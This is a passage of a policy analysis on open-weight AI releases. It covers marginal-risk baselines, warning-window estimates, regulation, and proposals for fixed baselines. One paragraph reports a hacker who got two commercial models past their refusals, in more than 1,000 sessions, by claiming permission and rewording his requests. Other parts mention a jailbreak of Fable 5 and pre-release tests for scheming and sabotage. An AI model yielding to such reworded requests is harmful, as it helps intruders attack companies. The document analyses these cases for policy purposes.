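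But counting training operations is a poor way to tell which of two models is more dangerous. If one developer used 4 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre open model, and another used 3 × 10^26 to train a closed model that was far better at hacking, the closed model would be free to export. This is the opposite of what the bureau's phrase "less powerful" suggests. Companies unsure of their position could rely on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, or ask the bureau for a ruling.

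The limit also depended on whoever published the largest model. ArentFox Schiff mentions no requirement that the model be American, so a Chinese release could apparently have loosened an American control meant partly to slow China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the rule on 15 January and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. The government has since withdrawn it, and the Federal Register's entry for the rule lists a later item headed "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The floating limit is evidence of how officials thought, but there is little evidence of how it would have worked.

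### California leaves other AI models out

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

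The definition excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

California's law doesn't count the risk from a chatbot explaining how to make a toxin if a library book contains much the same explanation, but it does if the only other source is an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. A developer therefore can't reduce its legal duty by pointing to an open-weight model that would have given the same answer.

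This baseline shifts somewhat as the web and libraries change. The Frontier Model Forum's objections seemed to call for a comparison like this, which keeps up with the rest of the world but leaves AI out. AI output will probably enter the baseline anyway, because people post what chatbots tell them. Once a model's explanation is on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, and the law would then discount a danger that AI had created.

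The exclusion also covers only information, so a developer can't use it to discount the risk that its model will carry out a cyberattack by itself or evade control, even if similar help is on the web.

California's definition doesn't forbid any release. Developers still set their own capability thresholds and decide what to do when a model crosses them, so a company could acknowledge a catastrophic risk and then argue that publishing adds little to it. But it would have to count the risk first and make that argument openly. The words about foundation models matter when comparing SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, because an exclusion for information available from "any source" would look almost the same but would let every open-weight release reduce what developers have to assess.

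### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 made the baseline a political issue. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of training on the answers of American models. A letter defending open models came out on 24 July 2026 with 25 signatories, and more than 70 companies eventually signed it. Google and OpenAI stayed out at first but joined over the following weekend.

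*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement that Nvidia published in full, argues that closed models aren't safe by default because hackers can break in, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders don't see. It urges governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

That standard works better for closed models than for open ones. A regulator can order a company to change a closed model that causes harm, but copies of a harmful open-weight model stay in use. By the time anyone has demonstrated the harm, other developers may have matched the open-weight model and cited it as a baseline for their own releases.

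The signatories reasonably worry that if governments restrict models on the basis of speculation, universities, start-ups and hospitals will suffer real losses to prevent a harm that may never occur. The letter also favours rigorous evaluation and attempts to break models, both of which developers can do before release, but it doesn't ask governments to require either.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

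Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese models based on its marginal effects. He said a ban would stop legitimate American businesses from using the models, but terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among them, so it would do nothing about misuse. He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition.

He proposed three other measures on Anthropic's website. The first two were that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China and act against companies that copy closed models by training on their answers at industrial scale. The third was mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering hacking, biology and whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

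Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He thinks tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they can't easily show how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine, so they would resolve only part of that question.

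Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims, but they don't show that either company is wrong.

### How capable is "sufficiently capable"?

Amodei's proposal appears to set a fixed baseline, since a model would face the same tests whatever its rivals had published. But that depends on how a law defines the models it covers.

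He mentions industry proposals that would test "the most capable models". Suppose a law covered every model within 10 points of the best one, on the invented scale used earlier. Closed models gain 2 points a month and open-weight models follow six months later, so open-weight models are always 12 points behind. Officials would test the closed models but never the open-weight ones, so every capability would reach the public in a downloadable, modifiable version that officials had not tested. If the law instead covered every model above 120 points, officials would test closed models when they passed 120 and open-weight models six months later.

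A law also needs to specify what happens when a model does badly in testing. Amodei's post doesn't set a passing threshold, or address whether a model should fail if it is dangerous but no more so than one already available. A regulator could run excellent tests, find that a new open-weight model gives novices serious help with weapons, and still approve it because Kimi K3 gives them the same help. The decision would then depend on a baseline that changes as new models are released, even though the tests measured absolute risk.

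### Foreign models that a national law can't reach

A government can require tests from developers under its jurisdiction, but it can't easily make a Chinese company wait for the results before publishing a model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones.

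This applies marginal-risk reasoning to a whole country's rules. It is convincing for capabilities that people can already download. But a restriction on American developers can still delay the first open release of capabilities that only closed American models have, and the delay is useful if defenders prepare during it. Chinese open models are widely used, which strengthens Stoica's point. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

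If Washington responded by leaving Chinese open models out of its tests, it would save work but lose the best information about the baseline that American developers use. By downloading and testing GLM-5.2, CAISI was able to show that the model never refused a set of hacking tasks. Without such tests, a developer citing a Chinese model would rely on the Chinese company's own scores or on private tests, and regulators could not check the comparison.

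Testing after release can also show that a model is weaker than advertised, which would undercut a rival's claim to be merely matching it. Amodei concedes that testing before release would have to be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because taking part is in China's interest too.

### What Beijing might do

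In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged both openness and security and called for better protection against loss of control. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may instead not have looked closely at the models.

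Besides price competition, Webster sees several reasons for Beijing to like open releases. They bring China goodwill and put its technology into products around the world. Chinese developers also lack the chips to serve many users while training new models, so it makes sense to let people run the models themselves. None of these reasons depends on what other open models already exist.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy, since China already monitors its internet closely and the most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change officials' minds, but cites the British and American finding that Chinese models still lagged well behind in hacking as evidence that the danger was not yet great enough. If that is how Beijing reasons, its tolerance will last only while its developers' models stay behind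 in hacking.

China could tighten control by treating model weights as a controlled export, but the effect would depend on whether publishing counted as exporting. The American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, so a Chinese rule that copied it would leave Moonshot and DeepSeek free to post their models. If publishing did count, every upload to Hugging Face would need official approval, and the leading open-weight developers would probably have to hold back their best models.

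The most permissive developer might then be a company in another country, such as France's Mistral, or an American company that had signed the July letter. Copies of Kimi K3 would still be available, so that developer could match K3 and claim to add almost no risk. To release a more dangerous model, it would have to justify the added risk without pointing to a Chinese release.

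## Is the warning window shrinking, and is this reasoning the cause?

A US testing law or a Chinese export control could delay the first open release of a dangerous capability, but the value of the delay depends on how long the warning window already is. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from two to ten months and conflict on whether the window is shrinking. There is less evidence on why it is short, and most of it suggests that marginal-risk reasoning is not the cause.

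### How long the window is

Most researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) writes this as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the date a closed model first reached its score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests, in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level.

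Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI builds a similar score from 16 benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while AISI's study covers only hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch's index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in days.

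| Source | Open-weight models measured | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April and June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
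| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, which for these models also means comparing closed with open.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro alone has five different lags:

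- About 2 months on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, according to CAISI.
- 3 to 6 months in DeepSeek's own judgment, which CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, quotes from the company's technical paper.
- 5 months on AISI's short hacking tasks.
- More than 7 months on AISI's simulated company network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was 7 months old and had not led the field in hacking.
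- About 8 months on CAISI's full set of tests.

The choice of tests explains much of this. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest and 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 100% and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tests like these can't separate strong models well because strong models all score near the top. PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look weak.

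CAISI's combined scores are 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, so its figures may understate the gap. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects the same of Kimi K3. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit his suspicion.

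Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the test results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). Its margin of error overlaps so much with Gemini 3 Pro's that the two may count as level under Epoch's rule. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, its average lag for 2026 would be six months instead of four. The looser rule suits defenders who want to know the earliest date attackers might have a skill.

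Epoch's average also includes days when no new open model came out. Suppose a new one comes out every two months, each 3.4 months behind on release day. The gap grows to 5.4 months just before the next release, so the daily average is 4.4 months even though the release-day gap is always 3.4. The release-day figure is closer to the warning window because it measures how long defenders had before the weights came out.

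But a release-day figure covers only the capabilities that open models have already matched. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In July, Kimi K3 still never gained full control of a target, though the leading American models often did, so the window for that skill was at least three months long and still open. Leaving out windows that are still open makes the average too short, just as leaving out current patients would make the average hospital stay look too short.

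### Do the tests understate open models?

AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates what open models can do, because it didn't look for the prompts and settings that would get the most out of them. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics problems, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

By Epoch's figures, the best open models in early 2026 were 8 points behind on the index and six months behind on the strict rule, or roughly 1.3 points a month. At that rate, a better prompt that raised an open model's score by one point would shorten the measured lag by about three weeks. Closed models can gain from better prompts too, so the real correction is probably smaller.

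Cost makes a bigger difference. AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with, regardless of price. One full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude.

Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. At that rate, an attacker who made 22 independent tries would have a 90% chance of at least one success. More tries wouldn't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, and on a real network the failed tries might set off alarms.

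Attackers can also retrain an open model. OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss suggest this matters more in biology than in hacking, where retraining barely improved the model. Estimates for hacking may therefore be off by only a few weeks, but that reasoning doesn't apply to biology.

### There is no good estimate for biology

There appears to be no published estimate, in months, of the warning window for biology. AISI says its hacking results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. This is a serious gap because defenders need the most time in biology.

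OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss allow a crude estimate of the warning window. OpenAI released o3, its closed comparison model, on 16 April 2025. Six weeks later, on 28 May, DeepSeek published the weights of R1-0528, which scored slightly higher than o3 on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Kimi K2, released less than three months after o3, came within about 2 points of it on the tacit knowledge test. But no open model in OpenAI's comparison had matched o3 by August on either test of fixing failed laboratory experiments.

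So the window may be very short for biological knowledge and much longer for practical troubleshooting. These scores are approximate, and if an earlier closed model matched o3 on some of the tests, as it might have, the window was longer. CAISI's science results also suggest a short window for knowledge. V4 Pro scored 74% on olympiad and research-style questions, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. Those questions cover physics and chemistry as well as biology, and none of them tests whether a model can help someone with laboratory work.

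### Is it shrinking?

The window was much longer in 2023 and 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later but did not fully catch up.

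Since then, Epoch AI's average for general ability has risen slightly, from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7. AISI's estimate is the better evidence of a trend in hacking because the same institute measured both periods, but it has not published the 2025 results in detail. Barry's later figure of six to seven months doesn't show that the hacking window has widened again, because the two figures rest on different tests. Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can construct a working attack, a skill at which Mythos Preview made a major advance. AISI's short tasks cover a wider range of skills, such as cryptography and taking programs apart.

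Later estimates are also hard to reconcile. Mozilla put the general lag at three to six months in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that estimate as four months. The safest reading is that the window shrank a lot by early 2025, has since stayed between three and eight months for general ability, and was shorter for hacking in the first half of 2026 than in 2025.

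The warning window can become more dangerous even if its length stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 was about four months behind in January 2025, and GLM-5.2 was about as far behind in June 2026, but GLM-5.2 could do far more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

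The length of the window also depends on the attacker's equipment. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Someone with only a home computer may therefore wait several months longer than a well-funded gang.

Software defenders use the warning window mainly for patching, but a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Once an open model can turn a published fix into an attack, defenders have only the time between publishing the fix and installing it, however long the gap between open and closed models.

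### Have closed developers loosened their safeguards?

If closed developers relax their safeguards in response to open models, they should do so for each capability soon after an open model reaches it. That prediction concerns capabilities that people can already download, not the newest closed models. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in 2026 without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards. The pause is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI judges danger in absolute terms, because no open model matched those systems and OpenAI had no open rival to cite. The evidence is limited in the same way when companies withhold their strongest closed models, and Epoch AI points out that they sometimes do so for commercial or competitive reasons.

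OpenAI promised to acknowledge publicly any use of its escape clause, and Anthropic's policy contained a similar promise until February 2026. Neither company appears to have announced that it was relaxing safeguards because of a rival, which is fairly good evidence that neither has openly used its clause. It is much weaker evidence about whether rivals have influenced their decisions through ordinary deployment reviews and relative thresholds, which let a company take rivals into account without announcing anything.

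Refusals are better evidence because outsiders can measure them. In OpenAI's mid-2025 tests, several open models came close to o3 on biology questions. In July 2026, the public versions of American closed models still answered fewer of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. If closed developers had loosened their safeguards to match open models, this gap should have disappeared. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open models as a few months behind closed ones on ability and far behind on safety.

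But CAISI measured this only once, so a company could have relaxed its filters considerably in the year before and still have been stricter than Z.ai. Companies might also have tightened their filters further if no open models had existed. To detect either effect, someone would have to put the same questions to the same closed model before and after an open model caught up with it.

One clearer case of tightening came in July 2025. Less than two months after DeepSeek published R1-0528, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and applied the stronger safeguards this requires. The claim predicts the opposite. But OpenAI's biology threshold has a fixed baseline, which an open rival can't raise. The case suggests that a fixed baseline works as intended, but it doesn't show how a company with a moving baseline would have behaved.

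The timing of the clauses offers some support for the claim that open models drove them. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek-R1 drew wide attention, and Google DeepMind added a reference to competitors to its framework in February 2025. But Anthropic's broad clause dates from October 2024 and predates R1. Several companies had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, which explains why so many new texts appeared that month. Google DeepMind dropped its broadest wording in September 2025, after a summer of strong open releases. If open models had been driving these texts, the wording should have become looser.

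Companies do face pressure to loosen guardrails, though mostly from outside. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that open-weight models have made strong guardrails on closed models largely pointless, and that governments should work on securing computer systems instead. He describes a hacker with modest skills who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording his request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine.

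This supports Uren's view that safeguards against ordinary hacking were stopping very little. It also makes the causal claim harder to test. Because the safeguards were weak to begin with, anyone who found equally weak ones a year later could easily assume that a company had loosened them after an open model caught up.

Some leaders of closed developers have asked for more oversight. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body in July 2026. Developers would share their models with it voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement would later become law. This is at odds with the view that companies use open models as an excuse to do less, but it is weak evidence about conduct, since proposals are easy to make and testing rules might burden open-weight rivals more than Google.

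### Could marginal-risk reasoning shorten the window?

The strict form of marginal-risk reasoning can't directly shrink the warning window, because a model that only matches the best existing open model doesn't advance the open frontier. Z.ai and Moonshot, the developers whose releases did advance that frontier in hacking, could not have relied on the strict form to justify those releases.

Gpt-oss is the best-documented release in which a developer used the marginal-risk comparison. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, published eleven days earlier, scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that gpt-oss advanced the open frontier in general ability. However, it led on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, so it may have slightly shortened the warning window for that skill.

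Marginal-risk reasoning could shrink the warning window indirectly in two ways. A looser version of the argument could move the frontier in small steps, and other developers could learn from a release, as Mowshowitz predicted Chinese developers would from gpt-oss. His prediction is plausible, but a short lag afterward doesn't confirm it, because Chinese companies had other ways to learn.

### What else keeps the window short?

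Closed developers' preferred explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July 2026 that it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but can't let them draw level or overtake. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

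If distillation is the main cause, open models should be weakest where closed models refuse to answer. The Decoder offered this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor hacking results. But CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, so filters on closed models don't seem to have held it back on hacking in particular. These two cases neither establish distillation as the main cause nor rule it out.

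The second explanation is that training takes less computing power than it did. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4 Pro, roughly a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which V4 Pro matched in CAISI's tests eight months later. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Even if it is right, DeepSeek might have saved computing power through better methods, through distillation, or because others had already found what would work.

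Neither explanation accounts for why companies publish their models. A Chinese company could train an excellent model and keep it closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, which customers can use only through an interface. Price competition and Beijing's encouragement of openness help explain why companies give away so many strong models, and these motives don't depend on which other open models exist. So the gap between Chinese and American models differs from the gap between open and closed ones, even though the two have recently been almost the same size.

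The causes do lead to different predictions about what would happen if circumstances changed:

| If the main cause is | The lag should |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Grow when closed developers hide their models' reasoning and block mass copying |
| Access to American chips | Grow when Washington restricts the chips that Chinese companies buy or rent |
| Cheaper training methods | Stay short despite both |
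| Competition and national policy | Jump when companies or governments stop publication, even if their private models stay close |
| Marginal-risk reasoning | Grow when developers stop citing existing open models |

Two of these changes began in late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could widen to nine months if the limits on distillation hold Chinese developers back further. The measurements so far don't settle whether this forecast is coming true. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. GLM-5.2 was only 9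 points behind the best closed model in June, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the two gaps aren't comparable.

Raschka puts the same Kimi model only 93 days behind. Both observations can be true if closed models have just made a large jump, because an open model can then match a score from three months ago and still be far behind the best closed models. In that case, the 93 days would be a poor guide to how long open developers will need to match the latest jump. Raschka also puts Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind, so access to American chips is not enough to keep an open-weight developer close to the frontier.

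The limits on chips and on distillation came within a few months of each other, so either could explain a wider gap in 2027. Comparing Z.ai with DeepSeek might help separate the two, because DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and depends less on rented American ones. If Z.ai fell behind while DeepSeek kept pace, the chip limits would be the more likely cause. If both fell behind, distillation would look more important. Neither outcome would test the effect of marginal-risk reasoning, because no major developer has stopped comparing its models with the open ones already available.

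## Can releases be compared with existing models without lowering the standard each time?

Comparing a new model with existing ones helps in judging misuse risk, because attackers gain little from a second tool that does the same thing. Several researchers, one think tank and some developers have proposed ways to keep the comparison without lowering the standard over time. Small permitted increases in risk can add up, and a single careless release can reset the standard for everyone. Most of the proposals address the first problem much better than the second.

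### Reporting both baselines

The easiest fix is for developers to make clear which baseline they use, as Alaga and Chen ask in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A developer could go further and report both. In the earlier laboratory example, 10 novices in 100 succeeded with 2021 tools, and 38 succeeded with the best open-weight model. Suppose five developers then release models one after another, and each model helps two more novices in 100 succeed than the one before.

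| Release | Novices who succeed, of 100 | Added to the best existing open model | Added to the tools of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 42 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 44 | 2 | 34 |
| 4 | 46 | 2 | 36 |
| 5 | 48 | 2 | 38 |

The third column looks equally reassuring for every release, while the last shows the risk climbing. But reporting both figures only changes what readers can see, and all five developers could still publish. If a sixth released a model that helped 60 novices, a seventh could match it and truthfully report an increase of 0 in the third column and 50 in the last.

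The fixed baseline also gets harder to measure. Researchers need a comparison group that works without AI, and ordinary search engines now include AI answers.

A company could also report both figures too vaguely to be useful. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that the safety results leading developers disclosed were often too vague to inform policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also notes that it is unclear whether a baseline that includes current AI systems includes the company's own. If it does, one company could publish all five models in the table and report an increase of 2 each time. To close this loophole, a company would have to date its fixed baseline and list the models in its moving one.

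Alaga and Chen also want developers to be more open about what drives the risk, which would help outsiders recalculate it. Their last and most demanding recommendation is that developers prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For open models, the reduction has to come from defences such as screening DNA orders and patching software. Those take time to build, so someone would have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable well before the risk reached it.

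### A ceiling on total risk

A ceiling would limit the total in the last column of the table. If a regulator allowed no model that helped more than 45 novices in 100, the fourth release would exceed the limit, however little it added to the third. This stops risk from building up through small increases. It can't undo a defector's release at 60, but it would show that the total had passed the limit, which a moving baseline would hide.

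Estimating the total risk is the hard part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into steps and uses historical rates, past cases and expert opinion to estimate each one as if nobody used a language model. It then estimates how much language models add. To test their review process, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three.

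That is a sensible test of whether a reviewer is paying attention, but one reviewer is a small sample, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the true probability. If one team puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, a ceiling between the two would forbid the release under the first estimate and allow it under the second. A company that could choose its estimators could easily get around the limit. For loss of control, the method has no AI-free baseline, so a ceiling would have to cover the whole risk.

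AISI and CAISI are the obvious bodies to monitor total risk because they already test models from several developers, but they mostly measure capabilities. Capping how capable published models can be would be a workable substitute for capping the total risk of misuse, but not of accidents. For accidents, the regulator would also have to decide which developers get the remaining risk allowance, and allocating it first come, first served would reward them for rushing.

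Developers may not be legally free to agree on a ceiling themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis from October 2026, warns that American antitrust law could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. A shared limit on releases would probably raise the same problem, so governments would need to set or approve it.

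The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would extend rules like California's to the whole United States. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill doesn't require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

### Accepting only a model that has passed

The EU's code lets companies compare a new model with a "safe reference model" only if the reference model already complies with the code. Applying this rule to releases generally would deal with the defector more directly than any other fix, because a careless developer's model wouldn't become the standard simply by being available to download.

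The rule has to require that a reference model passed its assessment, because being assessed proves little on its own. Kimi K3, for example, is well studied but would make a poor reference. Each reference must also have been through the full tests, so that developers can't build a chain in which each model is approved only by comparison with the last.

Comparing new models only with approved ones can make estimates of added risk less accurate. Suppose the best approved open model scores 100 on the invented capability scale used earlier, and a defector publishes one at 120. A careful developer with a model at 115 would have to report an increase of 15, although attackers could already use the stronger model. If the developer holds its model back, honest users lose some benefit while attackers are barely affected. Supporters of the rule have to argue that this loss is worth accepting so that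 one release can't loosen the standard for everyone.

A developer could get around the rule by comparing the wrong versions. Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI recommend testing each model both before and after its developer adds safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. They found that companies rarely do both. The invented scores below show how much harmful help two models give.

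| Model | Before safeguards | With safeguards | What an attacker can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed reference model | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| New open-weight model | 60 | 15 | 60 |

The real difference between the two models is 50 points, because an attacker can strip the safeguards from the new model's downloaded weights but can't easily do so with the closed model. Jailbreaks of the closed model would narrow the difference somewhat. Comparing the scores within each column hides this difference, since the new model looks safer in the first column and only slightly worse in the second.

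The problem already arises with real models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, describes Claude Mythos as the version of Anthropic's Fable 5 that has no safeguards and that Anthropic offered only to trusted organisations. A developer who claimed to match "Anthropic's model" could mean either version.

### Staying stricter than the rival

OpenAI's escape clause requires its safeguards to remain more protective than a careless rival's. This prevents companies from undercutting one another's safeguards only if they can measure those safeguards accurately.

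Suppose two companies both score 60 on an invented scale of safeguards. Each may relax its safeguards as long as it stays 1 point above the other, but each underestimates the other's score by 4 points. The first company estimates its rival's score at 56 and drops to 57. The rival then estimates the first company's score at 53 and drops to 54. Each new score is 3 points below the last, so after ten turns the lower score is 30, even though each company always believed it was the stricter one.

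A larger margin would keep the standard from falling. If each company had to stay 5 points above its rival, the first would need a score of 61 and couldn't relax. The margin has to exceed the likely error, but companies don't know how large that error is. It may well be in the dangerous direction, given the self-serving bias that Williams and colleagues warn about.

OpenAI's clause is harder to use than this example suggests, because the company must first confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, and a gap of 4 points shouldn't be enough to show that. If the rival does lack them, the clause still allows one large drop. A fixed minimum score of, say, 50 would limit that drop whatever other companies do. The company would then have to keep some safeguards that attackers could avoid by switching models.

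### Outside checks on claims of parity

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from foreigners, so it suspended access for everyone. It called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did, but the government did not treat that claim as settling the matter.

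According to the Center for AI Safety, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Anthropic may have been right about the other models, but that would not have been enough. The episode also shows how disruptive such checks can be, since customers lost the model for more than two weeks over a claim that there was no agreed way to test. Anthropic later asked for a shared industry method of rating how serious a jailbreak is.

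*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, decided to publish the weights of its Inkling models. The company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called a finding that they didn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether they would make harmful abilities easier to use, for example by being easy to customise. OpenAI had left ease of use out of its calculations for gpt-oss.

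Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, each in a different area:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out help with weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines Lab also retrained the models to find their worst-case abilities, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. This comparison is more careful than most, although the company chose the testers and wrote up the result. But it doesn't address how risk accumulates across releases, because the company used a moving baseline. A slightly stronger model next year could pass the same tests for the same reason.

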